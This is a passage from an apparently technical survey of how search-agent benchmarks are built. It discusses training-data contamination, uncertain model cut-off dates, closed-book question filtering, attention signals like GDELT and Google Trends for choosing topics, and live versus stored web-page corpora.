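The formula also favours longer articles. He et al. divide by the length of the human list to stop a model from gaining by writing more. This caps the score at 1, but an extra statement can still improve the best pairing and can never worsen it. The thresholds add uncertainty too. At 0.6, the embedding scores disagree with the human labels on about a fifth of claims, and He et al. chose that threshold using the same labels. Requiring all three scores to pass should remove some false alarms, but it also misses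 some real cases.

The flagged shares are best read as rough estimates of how often a model can produce the right kind of evidence without searching. A model can do this by remembering or by guessing. Both are a problem for a search benchmark, but they need different remedies. Choosing later events makes it less likely that the model remembers the news in question, but it doesn't help when a question relies on old facts or is easy to guess.

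The effect on the benchmark's overall score is much smaller than 11 points, because most claims aren't flagged. Multiplying each model's accuracy gap by its share of flagged claims gives an inflation of 1.0 points (DeepSeek) to 3.2 points (Qwen). Some of that may not be contamination, because a claim about a well-documented old fact is also easier to check by searching. However, He and colleagues compared flagged and unflagged claims from the same sources and months, and found them similar in topic and style. They also found that Qwen and Gemini 3 Pro made fewer exploratory searches on flagged claims. They suggest that the models had learned where to look during training, but claims that are easier to check would also need fewer exploratory searches.

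The evidence about rankings is weaker. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Macro-F1 on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest, but each model had its own set of flagged claims, so the models weren't compared on the same questions. He et al. also tested all six models on the 154 claims that no score had flagged for any of them. DeepSeek came first, with 55.9% against 51.7% for GPT-5.2. Only 19 of those claims were supported and 30 unsettled, so a few different answers could change the order.

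### Closed-book scores on recent news

A more direct test is to turn off search, as Zhang and colleagues did on LiveNewsBench, where models write short answers. Nine models scored between 3.5 and 21.5% without search and between 27 and 84.5% with it. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% on LiveNewsBench and 74.3% on FreshQA, whose questions are fixed. This is good evidence for premise 2 on LiveNewsBench, though the models may have known or guessed some answers.

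Those answers probably come more from inference than from reading about the events. GPT-5.2's stated cut-off is seven months later than Gemini 3 Pro's, but its closed-book score was only one point (two questions) higher. Zhang and colleagues told the question-writing model to avoid anything answerable with knowledge from before January 2025. That instruction doesn't rule out facts from the following months that GPT-5.2 could have learned.

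Even a modest closed-book score can affect a comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with search and GPT-4.1 scored 72.5%, but search raised GPT-5.2's score by 52.5 points, from 21.5%, and GPT-4.1's by 58.5 points, from 14.0%. The 1.5-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which model searches better. The gain is an imperfect measure of search ability too, since GPT-5.2 might also have found by searching the answers it already knew.

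The format of the questions matters a great deal. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 2,350 OKBench questions from the news of 22 March 2025, about 17 months after its cut-off. It got 60.0% right without any documents when it could choose from four options, and 17.7% when it had to write the answer. Blind guessing would give 25%. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have known about 47%:

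$$\frac{0.60 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.47$$

This is still far above 17.7%, so the model must often have recognised the right option or ruled out the wrong ones. The written answers had to match the key almost exactly, but that explains little of the difference, because GPT-4o scored 96.6% with options and 91.8% without when Li and colleagues gave it the source article. Short written answers, which iAgentBench and LiveNewsBench both use, therefore protect against guessing much better than multiple-choice questions do.

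Li and colleagues also asked people whether questions were fresh, meaning answerable only from that day's news. About 92% of 200 questions were clear enough, but only 66% were judged both clear and fresh. Freshness was hard to judge. Four reviewers rejected between 4 and 26 of their 60 questions for not being fresh, although they mostly had different questions. Of 40 questions that two people reviewed, only two were judged not fresh by both. One reviewer asked about a Senate bill whose text had been online for months before any newspaper covered it. A model trained on that text might not need the day's news to answer, even if the details were new to most readers.

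In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) compared 200 questions about specific facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 with 200 generic questions on related themes. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for "not enough information". Without search, five models got at least 98.5% of the generic questions right, but only 19 to 39% of the article-specific ones. They chose the fifth option for many of the article-specific questions. When they answered one, they were right 69 to 79% of the time.

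That rate is high partly because of which questions the models answered, so it doesn't mean that most of the set was guessable. But some questions clearly were, such as one that asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Indian markets usually quote gold by the 10 grams and silver by the kilogram, so the unit points to gold. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had no people check the questions, and they found some with wrong answer keys or references to an unnamed article.

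Their results with search show that a correct answer doesn't prove the model searched. Mistral Small could search but often didn't, and it gave 42 of its 80 correct answers to article-specific questions without searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched much more, on 98 to 99% of questions that contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent" and on 77 to 82% of those that didn't. A benchmark can therefore support premise 2 better if it logs searches as well as answers.

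### Why cut-off dates are uncertain

A model can have several cut-off dates. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests how far models' financial knowledge extends, distinguishes the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable from the date of its latest training data. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and that its training data runs to July 2025. The benchmark's own measurement also gave February. The model may still know some facts from the months in between, so a question from May 2025 may or may not be new to it.

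Some developers give no training cut-off date, or give only partial information about it. *FinCutBench* found no explicit cut-off for four Qwen models. For DeepSeek V4.1, it found a date for some of the training material and a rough period for the web crawl, but no overall cut-off for a later update. The missing date matters because developers can add newer text in an update after the main training run.

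Researchers sometimes give different cut-off dates for the same model. He and colleagues give GPT-5.2's cut-off as August 2025, whereas *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, gives September 2024. An article from early 2025 would be new to the model if the earlier date is right, but could be in its training data if the later one is.

Asking a model for its cut-off date doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cut-off dates given by developers with those given by the models and with measurements of the models' knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cut-off as April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. The measurements found two drops in its knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. This suggests that a model's knowledge can decline in stages instead of stopping on one day.

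*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as the limit of its knowledge, because a model can know about events from a few months after its stated cut-off. A model whose weights don't change can't have learned about anything that happened after its release, unless the developer adds the information later, for example in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that accompany a user's question).

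This rule is safe, but testers have to replace questions often when new models come out often, since each release makes more existing questions unsafe. *FinCutBench* measured a Gemini model's knowledge up to March 2026, and OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the training data of its Astra model. The late-2025 events in LiveNewsBench's first test set fall before the cut-off for both models, so a tester needs a newer edition even if the old one never leaked.

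### Why scores can fall after a cut-off

Some researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cut-off. If the model does worse on the later ones, they suspect it had seen the earlier ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from recent medical cases, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cut-off, by at most about 4 points. It attributes the drop to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The later cases could also be harder.

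The advantage on older tasks can disappear when researchers control for difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before its cut-off and 42.1 on those from after. On hard tasks, it scored 12.2 before the cut-off and 20.1 after. The margins of error are wide, and there was no consistent advantage for older tasks.

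The wording of questions also affects whether models do worse on material published after their training cut-offs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs. The researchers then blanked out words in abstracts from the same kinds of papers and asked models to fill them in. In one set of these tests, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cut-offs, and in another the drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points. A model may have read the paper in both cases, but it can use that memory more easily when the question repeats the paper's wording.

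This matters for benchmarks like iAgentBench, where a language model writes the questions from web pages. The tested model may have read those pages even if its score stays steady across the cut-off, and it may not have read them even if its score drops.

In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to guarantee that facts were new to the model by using only those that changed after its cut-off. For example, they asked which team Lionel Messi plays for after his move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. They excluded changes that returned to the previous answer. This avoids most old facts, but it depends on knowing the cut-off accurately and doesn't prevent the model from guessing the answer.

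Wu and colleagues gave the models a document containing the answer, and most still did worse on questions about events after their training cut-offs. They conclude that contamination inflated the earlier scores. But the later questions are also harder because the document contradicts what the model learned. One Mistral model chose the outdated option more often as the questions became more recent, rising from 6.4% to 13.3% of the time. Some models' scores also began to fall before their cut-offs, probably because less had been written about the most recent events when developers collected the training text.

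One way to separate difficulty from exposure is to predict how hard a task should be before looking at the results. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does this for agent tasks and subtracts the predicted difficulty from the observed difficulty. A task that is much easier than predicted may be familiar to the agents, but a poor prediction can produce the same difference. Auditors can use these differences to choose which tasks to check.

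### Deleting questions that models can already answer

A common remedy is to ask models every question without search and delete those they answer correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this filter on questions for training a search model. *RECON* (2026), a test of how agents use long documents, applied the filter with three models, each allowed to decline to answer. It removed the 190 of 1,604 questions that at least two models answered correctly.

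Using models as filters removes many questions about old facts and questions with easily guessed answers, whatever the date on the page. It is inexpensive to run and doesn't require anyone to know a model's cut-off, but it biases the benchmark against the models used as filters.

Suppose two models, A and B, each know the answers to 20 of 100 questions, including 10 that both know. When either model doesn't know an answer, it finds it by searching 70% of the time. On the full test, both would score 76%. If the designers use A as the filter and delete the 20 questions it knows, A knows none of the remaining 80 and scores 70%. B still knows 10 of them and finds 70% of the other 70, for a score of about 74%. B now leads by almost 4 points, although they are equally good at searching.

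The bias can also favour the models used for filtering, depending on which questions the filter keeps. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used several models to select its questions and noted that this might favour them. To check, it compared models from the same families with three from other families. Search benchmarks could do the same by testing models that were not used for filtering.

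Lucky guesses can also cause good questions to be deleted. A model that knows nothing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so a single attempt would delete a quarter of the good questions. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI research assistants, deletes a multiple-choice question only if two models both get it right. If both guessed blindly and independently, this would happen about 6% of the time. Requiring at least two correct answers out of three would delete about 16%. It therefore helps to let models decline to answer, as *RECON* does.

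Bad luck has the opposite effect, because a question that a model can guess half the time has an even chance of surviving one attempt. The filter model's closed-book score on the surviving questions is zero by construction, but the model would get some of them right on a second try. Running each model several times would give a better estimate of how guessable a question is.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the information. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local areas. Models that knew about the change could give the new answer when a question mentioned it, but otherwise they often gave the old one. A closed-book filter would treat those questions as new to the model and keep them. During a search, a passing mention of the reform might be enough for the model to recall the answer.

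Testers can keep every question and publish each model's closed-book results next to its search results, question by question. Readers can then see how many correct answers might not have needed a search. They can also compare models on only the questions that none of them answered closed-book, which treats those models alike. This can leave very few questions. He and colleagues, for example, kept 154 of their 901 claims. It also shifts the test away from the topics that attract the most attention, because models tend to know most about those.

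## Choosing topics from public attention

iAgentBench and similar benchmarks are meant to cover the popular topics that closed-book filtering tends to remove. They use an attention signal, such as news volume or trending searches, to choose topics. Premise 3 is that such a signal identifies what people want to know. Whether this is true depends on what the signal counts.

### What each signal counts

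GDELT counts news articles. It tracks media in over 100 languages and, since 2013, has listed the people, organisations, places and themes that its software finds in each article, according to *Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters* (2014). These lists make up its Global Knowledge Graph. Dammu and colleagues take daily snapshots of the graph and make each candidate seed query by joining a prominent name to an action phrase.

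Google's Trending Now page lists searches that have recently surged and relate to a news story, according to Google's *Explore the searches that are Trending now*. Google measures each surge against a predicted baseline, so something many people look up every day, such as how to renew a passport, wouldn't normally appear.

The page goes back only seven days. In *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved daily copies of it from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026, collecting 7.6 million trend episodes from 125 countries. An episode is one continuous surge in one place, and the median episode lasted 3.3 hours.

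Wikipedia provides two signals of public attention: an article's page views and the number of edits volunteers make to it. LiveNewsBench relies on Wikipedia's archive of current events, where volunteers decide which events to list.

News feeds automatically list an outlet's latest items, and the benchmark designer chooses the outlets. The last kind of signal is a log of the questions or searches that people and agents send to a deployed system. Logs fit the premise best because they contain actual requests, but companies rarely publish them.

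| Signal | What it counts | Delay | Past data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Published articles | 15 minutes, or a day for daily files | Free archive, with gaps | Heavily covered countries and reprinted stories |
| Google Trending Now | Searches above their usual level | About 10 minutes | Seven days from Google | Sport and weather; no data for China |
| Wikipedia views | Visits to an article | Hours | Public archive | Topics that already have an article |
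| Wikipedia edits | Changes to an article | Seconds | Full history | The interests of volunteer editors |
| News feeds | New items from chosen outlets | Minutes | Mostly what the designer saves | The designer's choice of outlets |
| Assistant and agent logs | Questions or searches sent | Up to the owner | Rarely public | The users of one product |

A one-day delay hardly matters for a quarterly benchmark. Past data matters more, because nobody can rebuild an old edition without the signal for that period. The GDELT Project lets anyone download its whole database for free, but *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) lists 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files missing from the project's Knowledge Graph between 14 June and 2 July 2025. Klimin used web archives to reconstruct records for 281,620 articles, about 14% of the expected number, and warns that they can't support exhaustive counts. The reconstructed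 records would therefore be a poor basis for ranking topics by coverage.

Designers who use Trending Now have to save the trends within a week or rely on someone else's copy. The archive Urman and colleagues built is missing about 14 days, mostly in September 2025, because of server failures.

### How iAgentBench scores a seed

Dammu and colleagues pool the candidate seeds from a time window and give each seed $q$ a score:

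$$S(q) = \log(1 + A(q)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Geo}(q) + \beta\,\mathrm{Freq}(q) + \gamma\,\Delta t(q) + \delta\,\mathrm{Spec}(q) - \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(q)$$

- $A$ is a measure of attention. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 to 200 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.
- $\mathrm{Geo}$ is how widely the topic appears geographically.
- $\mathrm{Freq}$ is how many times the topic appears in the data.
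- $\Delta t$ is the range of dates that the signal covers, from first appearance to last.
- $\mathrm{Spec}$ is a small bonus for specific topics.
- $\mathrm{Cov}$ is a penalty for topics that appear nearly every day, which are often generic terms.

The Greek letters are weights, and the paper doesn't give their values. It also doesn't explain how the terms are scaled, which matters just as much. If $\mathrm{Freq}$ were a raw count in the thousands, it would far outweigh the other terms unless $\beta$ were tiny.

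Three invented seeds show how much depends on the weights. Over a 30-day window, "dock strike port closure" appears in 400 articles, on 9 days within a 10-day span. "Peace talks delegation", which concerns a long war, appears in 900 articles on 24 days spread across the window. "Weather warning" appears in 3,000 articles and on all 30 days.

This example assumes no separate measure of attention, so $A$ is the number of articles. $\mathrm{Freq}$ is that number divided by 3,000, $\Delta t$ is the span divided by 30, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the share of days on which the seed appears. $\mathrm{Geo}$ and $\mathrm{Spec}$ are made-up values on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are all 1. The last two columns give the score for two values of $\eta$.

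| Seed | $\log(1+A)$ | Geo | Freq | $\Delta t$ | Spec | Cov | Score, $\eta = 1$ | Score, $\eta = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock strike port closure | 5.99 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.36 | 5.56 |
| Peace talks delegation | 6.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 | 8.80 | 4.00 |
| Weather warning | 8.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.81 | 3.81 |

When $\eta$ is 1, the weather ranks first and the strike last. Both news stories outrank the weather only if $\eta$ is above about 6, and at that point the strike also ranks above the peace talks. Changing this one weight reverses the order, so an outsider can't tell from the formula alone which topics the benchmark would choose.

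The example also counts coverage twice. When no attention figure is available, Dammu and colleagues derive $A$ from daily observations, so $A$ may largely duplicate $\mathrm{Freq}$. Doubling the number of articles about the strike would add 0.69 to its score through $A$ and another 0.13 through $\mathrm{Freq}$.

The $\Delta t$ term favours long-running stories, which is odd for a score meant to reward temporal specificity. It also works against premise 2, since a model's training data is more likely to cover an old war than last week's strike. The $\mathrm{Cov}$ penalty offsets this only for stories that are in the news most days. A topic that appeared only on the first and last days of the month would get the full benefit of $\Delta t$ and almost no penalty.

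The formula also scores each seed separately, so several seeds about the same strike could all rank near the top unless another step removes the duplicates.

### News coverage and what people want to know

The Knowledge Graph records what news outlets publish. It doesn't measure how many people read an article or searched for its subject, although Dammu and colleagues call their topics "traffic-driven" and say they reflect "what users were actively seeking".

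Coverage and public interest must overlap to some extent because editors want readers, but editors also publish stories that few people read. Coverage can also create interest. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, point to a long line of research on how the media influence which issues people consider relevant. This is less of a problem for a benchmark, since people may still ask an assistant about a topic they came to care about because of the coverage.

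Searches measure demand more directly, but most are about things these benchmarks aren't designed to test. Urman and colleagues classified the top 50 trends of 2025 in each of 20 countries. Sport often made up 50 to 80% of them, and politics was a small share in most countries. The exceptions included Ukraine, where many people searched for air-raid alerts and power cuts, and Japan, where many searched for tsunami warnings. A benchmark that sampled topics in proportion to these trends would consist largely of sport and weather. Designers may have good reasons to prefer politics, business and disasters, but that preference doesn't come from the search data.

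Few people may want to ask a particular question even when its topic is popular. One trend in the archive is also a football match between Manchester United and Bodø/Glimt, and the searches Google grouped under it include the line-ups and where to watch the game. A question about how the match affected a club's finances would be on the same topic, but hardly anyone may have wanted to ask it. Evidence of public attention can support the choice of topics, but the choice of questions needs separate evidence, such as logs of what people asked.

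GoogleTrendArchive could be used to test part of the premise. For a period in 2025, someone could rank seeds by GDELT coverage and check how many were also trending searches on the same days. They could do the same with Wikipedia page views. A large overlap would be good evidence that coverage tracks demand, but a small one would be harder to interpret because Trending Now leaves out topics that people search for steadily.

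### How well GDELT measures the news

GDELT isn't a complete record of the news either. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares the two news collections over the first half of 2023. GDELT had 96.4 million articles from 63,325 websites, and Common Crawl News had 103.9 million from 27,032. Only 4,626 websites were in both. GDELT's ten largest sources included MSN and Yahoo News, which republish stories from other outlets, so GDELT can count one report several times.

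The choice of sources may matter less for the biggest stories. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT with Event Registry, a similar service. The two differed sharply in their sources and number of articles, but the geography of their news was "extremely similar". This is some evidence that the choice of sources has little effect on which countries get covered, but it doesn't show that both services would rank the same topics highest.

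Studies of GDELT's accuracy give mixed results. Hoffmann and colleagues review several about protests. In one, GDELT's figures correlated at 0.80 with a dataset hand-coded from the *New York Times*. In another, its daily counts for Egypt correlated at 0.84 with those of another automated database. But comparisons for Latin America gave correlations below 0.3. When researchers followed GDELT's working links to supposed protests, only 21% led to a report of an actual protest.

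The GDELT Project's *Columbia Journalism School Studies Media Coverage of Syrian Conflict Using GDELT* reports a more favourable result. Researchers compared 100 randomly chosen records of events in Syria with the original articles and found that between 72.6 and 94.7% of the entries were correct, depending on the field. The protest check tested whether the right kind of event had happened at all, which may partly explain why its result was so much worse.

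These studies all examined GDELT's event database, but iAgentBench uses GDELT's Knowledge Graph. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, warns against applying their results to the graph and found only one earlier study that checked the graph directly. That study covered 100 articles and found that the software tended to assign themes even when none were present. The software isn't public, so outsiders can't trace how such errors arise.

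Many of these errors would do little harm to a benchmark. If GDELT places the port strike in the wrong city, a web search can still find the right pages. Errors that inflate the counts are more serious, because the counts determine which seeds get chosen. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that new events in GDELT are hard to tell from old ones that the media are reporting again. The anniversary of a disaster could therefore produce a seed about an event that is already in every model's training data.

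### Popular topics and familiar answers

Heavily covered topics matter to more people, but they also tend to be the ones models have learned most about in training. *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016) summarises Kwak and An's earlier work on GDELT, which found that international news agencies play an important role in world coverage. Many websites print the same agency report with few changes, and a model memorises a text more easily if its training data includes many copies.

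The seed score strengthens this effect. Four of its terms ($A$, $\mathrm{Geo}$, $\mathrm{Freq}$ and $\Delta t$) tend to rise with coverage, and only $\mathrm{Cov}$ works in the other direction.

iAgentBench's closed-book scores are consistent with this. The four models that Dammu and colleagues tested got between 35.6 and 58.4% of the questions right without searching, whereas no model got above 21.5% on LiveNewsBench. They did about as well on the static HotpotQA, with scores between 42.0 and 57.4%. Taking topics from the news evidently left many questions that these models could answer without searching. Popularity may not be the main reason, though, since guessable answers or older events would have the same effect.

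A topic can be both relevant and novel, since a sudden event can get heavy coverage and still be new to every model. Signals that measure a change in attention, as Trending Now does, should pick up more of these events than signals that measure total attention. But a surge can also be routine. In the archive, "weather" trended 4,439 times in 121 countries, and "real madrid" 3,664 times in 124. A question about Real Madrid might not be new if it covers the club's history instead of the result of its latest match.

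Designers could show the trade-off by sampling topics at several levels of coverage and reporting closed-book and search scores for each level. Readers could then see whether a model's advantage comes mainly from the most widely covered stories.

### Whose attention gets counted

El Ouadi and Beskow found that 36% of GDELT's news articles were in English, more than in any other language. GDELT translates articles from other languages and publishes their records in separate files, so a benchmark that uses only the English files will miss stories that only the local non-English press covers.

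*Scalable prediction of global online media news virality* (2018) reports that GDELT also has a bias towards US domestic news. To reduce this bias, the study used the 2,000 most active news sites and 500 random events from each country. A benchmark could similarly set a quota of seeds for each country. iAgentBench's $\mathrm{Geo}$ term instead favours stories that appear in many places. About 95% of the search trends whose spread Urman and colleagues analysed reached fewer than 20 countries, so this term would put most of what people search for at a disadvantage.

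Search data has different gaps. Trending Now doesn't cover China, and local search engines are more popular than Google in Russia and South Korea. The number of trends also isn't proportional to population. The archive has 146,587 trends for Japan and 85,897 for India, which has more than ten times as many people. Internet access and Google's unpublished thresholds for detecting a trend could each explain part of the difference.

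Hoffmann and colleagues point out that media in countries with little press freedom often underreport certain kinds of event. GDELT's foreign outlets may fill some of these gaps, but a protest that no outlet reports can't become a seed. Local search data might show interest in it, if people feel safe searching for it.

Attention signals can also increase the attention they measure. Urman and colleagues warn that people may search for a topic because they saw it on the trending list, and that website owners may write pages to attract those searches. If a benchmark's sources are public, a publisher could flood them with articles on a topic it wants tested, or a search company could prioritize the topics the benchmark is likely to choose. Quotas for each source and a check across two different signals would make such exploitation harder.

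### Rare questions and the NEEDLE benchmark

A benchmark built only from news coverage or trending searches will almost never include questions that few people ask. *NEEDLE* (Gusev, Petri and Styskin) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether the same General Motors sensor fits both the 2007 and 2008 models of two trucks. Each such question is rare, but together they may make up a large part of what people need from a search system.

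Dammu and colleagues can reply that older question sets are no more representative. They argue that many of these sets come from trivia or from whatever was convenient for the designers, and so differ from what people ask. SimpleQA is also biased because its designers collected questions that GPT-4 family models got wrong. Choosing topics by public attention avoids selecting them for a particular model's mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat trivia as the standard, but they don't show that trending topics are a fair sample of people's needs. Obscure factual questions are also useful for testing whether a system can find a page that few other pages link to.

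NEEDLE compares search engines, not the models that use them, on both popular and rare topics. Its makers work for Keenable, which sells web search to AI agents. The benchmark rebuilds its news queries every hour from news feeds and Google Trends. Other sets of queries cover company facts, scientific papers, US legal documents, and rare names or terms. The queries about rare names or terms come from public logs of searches by AI agents.

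For NEEDLE's news set, a program takes the newest item from about 124 feeds and Google Trends and turns it into a keyword query, as gmagazine describes. It sends the same query to 15 search services. A judge model rates each result from 0 to 4 using its title and an extract of at most 2,000 characters, without knowing which service returned it. Each service's score covers its top five results, with more credit for good results near the top and a deduction for duplicates. NEEDLE then compares each score with a ceiling, the score of an imaginary engine that returns the best results found by any of the services.

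This needs no answer key, which would be hard to write for a story less than an hour old. But the judge never opens the pages, so a false report with a relevant title could still get a high rating. The ceiling also can't reveal good pages that all the services missed.

Gusev and colleagues report that Keenable averaged 75% of the ceiling over a week, ahead of Exa at 74%, Perplexity at 59% and Google at 53%. Keenable has a conflict of interest because it ranked its own product first, by one point. It also chose the feeds, and an engine that indexes those outlets quickly will do well on the news queries. The code is open, so others can run the comparison with different feeds.

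On the rare queries, Exa led in late August 2026 with 55.7% of the ceiling, followed by Keenable with 47.0%, while Bing reached 19.9%. On company facts, Exa scored 0.910, about 94% of the 0.965 ceiling. NEEDLE scores the two sets differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the best engine fell far short of the pooled results on rare queries, and a test made only of trending topics could miss that weakness.

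The agent logs aren't a direct record of people's needs either. Gusev and colleagues note that agents send bursts of searches within seconds and keep revising the wording, for example by adding exact phrases or date limits. One person's request can therefore appear as dozens of queries. Sampling from such logs gives more weight to requests that take many searches, unless the designer first groups the queries by task.

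## Collecting web pages for each question

Once a benchmark has a seed query, it needs web pages to write questions from. Premise 4 is that these are the pages a person or agent searching on the topic would read. Dammu and colleagues write the query-conditioned corpus for a seed $q$ as

$$\mathcal{D}(q) = \{d_1, \ldots, d_N\}$$

where $d_1$ to $d_N$ are the pages that a search returned. The corpus also depends on which engine ran the search, when it ran and how many results the designers kept. For iAgentBench, the paper mentions only "a standard search API", a service that lets programs run searches, and gives no value for $N$.

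### Three ways to supply evidence

A benchmark can let systems search the live web during the test, as LiveNewsBench does. It can also give them a saved set of web pages for each question, or have them search one fixed collection of pages built for all the questions.

| Arrangement | What stays the same | What an auditor can check | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Questions and answer keys | The pages an agent opened, if the tester saved them | Nothing in principle, but the agent's failures are hard to separate from the search engine's |
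| Recorded slice | Questions, keys and pages | Every page the model received | Writing queries and choosing pages |
| Fixed shared corpus | Questions, keys, pages and usually the search program | Every page the agent could have found | Coping with the size of the live web and its constant changes |

Live tests come closest to real use. *LiveResearchBench*, for example, has 100 expert-curated tasks that require reports based on many live websites. But such tests are hard to repeat. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a free search environment for research agents, notes that commercial search services keep their methods private and change them continually. Two agents tested six months apart through the same service may therefore have used quite different search engines.

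### Earlier benchmarks with saved pages

Researchers saved search results alongside questions long before search agents existed. MS MARCO (2016) took questions from Bing's search logs and paired them with passages from pages Bing found. TriviaQA (2017) used questions written by trivia enthusiasts and gathered web and Wikipedia pages for them afterwards. SearchQA (2017) took questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and saved the snippets Google returned for them.

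*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, stored whole pages. Its designers searched Brave using the text of each question and kept up to 50 pages per question, about 220,000 in all. They also based the KDD Cup 2024 competition on it. According to *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024), one task supplied five pages per question, and a harder one supplied 50 pages along with simulated databases.

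CRAG used a language model to judge whether the stored pages contained enough information to answer each question. The estimated share of questions with enough information was 85% overall, 93% for questions based on web content and 74% for those based on databases of facts. A system limited to the stored pages would therefore have lacked the information to answer about one question in seven.

iAgentBench works in the opposite order, collecting the pages first and writing the question from them. This should ensure that the slice contains the answer. It doesn't ensure that someone who searches for the answer will find the same pages.

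### FutureSearch's stored pages

Fifty pages are too few for an agent to search realistically. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) stored thousands of pages for each task. Bosse, Evans and colleagues work at FutureSearch, which does AI-based research and forecasting for clients, and about 40% of their original 89 tasks came from client work. One task is to find the total number of Class II medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. FutureSearch now lists 169 tasks.

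A program collected the pages by searching for background on the task, using what it found to write more specific searches, and repeating the process. For a task about major cybersecurity incidents, it might search for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports. Bosse and colleagues did not use an agent because an agent might have gathered only the pages that similar agents would look for. The median number of stored pages ranged from about 10,000 for tasks that check a claim to 111,000 for tasks that gather evidence on a topic.

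Agents search these pages through a system called RetroSearch. It sends the agent's query to Google, removes every result that isn't in storage, and writes new snippets from the stored text. The stored pages don't change, but their order comes from Google on the day of the test, and an agent can find a page by searching only if Google still returns it. As newer pages fill Google's results, RetroSearch will remove more of them, so an agent tested in two years may get fewer results than one tested today.

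FutureSearch also uses stored pages to test forecasting. In *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), agents predict events whose outcomes are already known, using only pages collected before the outcome, which is called pastcasting. The second version has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 pages each (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026). The third has 2,386 questions. Each has its own cutoff dates, and the server doesn't return later pages whatever the agent asks for, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026).

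Liptay and colleagues used the second version to test how much an agent's own research matters. Four models forecast the same questions twice, once by searching the stored pages and once using research summaries that someone else's system had prepared. The table shows their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

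| Model | Own search | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude did much better when it could search, while the other three models barely changed. Gemini would have ranked first in a test that only supplied evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries came from the live web and were much shorter than the pages an agent could read. Still, it is good evidence that giving every model the same material can hide a difference in research skill.

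Even 10,000 pages may not include the one with the key information. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them its probability was on the wrong side of 50% every time. They couldn't tell whether the key information was missing from the stored pages, the question was too hard, or the outcome was unlikely.

### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed corpus

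In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fixed corpus for BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. It provided evidence for 1,142 of the 1,266 questions. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements where the evidence fell short. In the end, 830 questions remained.

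A corpus with only evidence documents would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distracting ones. They used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of about six evidence documents and 76 distracting ones.

This arrangement lets Chen and colleagues change one part of a system at a time. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a standard program that matches keywords, and 35.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning. When they gave it all the evidence documents for each question, it got 93.5%. For this model, most of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, a step that a test with a supplied slice leaves out.

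Chen and colleagues note that the corpus doesn't cover interactive pages, multimedia or PDFs that their software couldn't read. It may also favour pages that o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the evidence.

### Scores on live and stored pages

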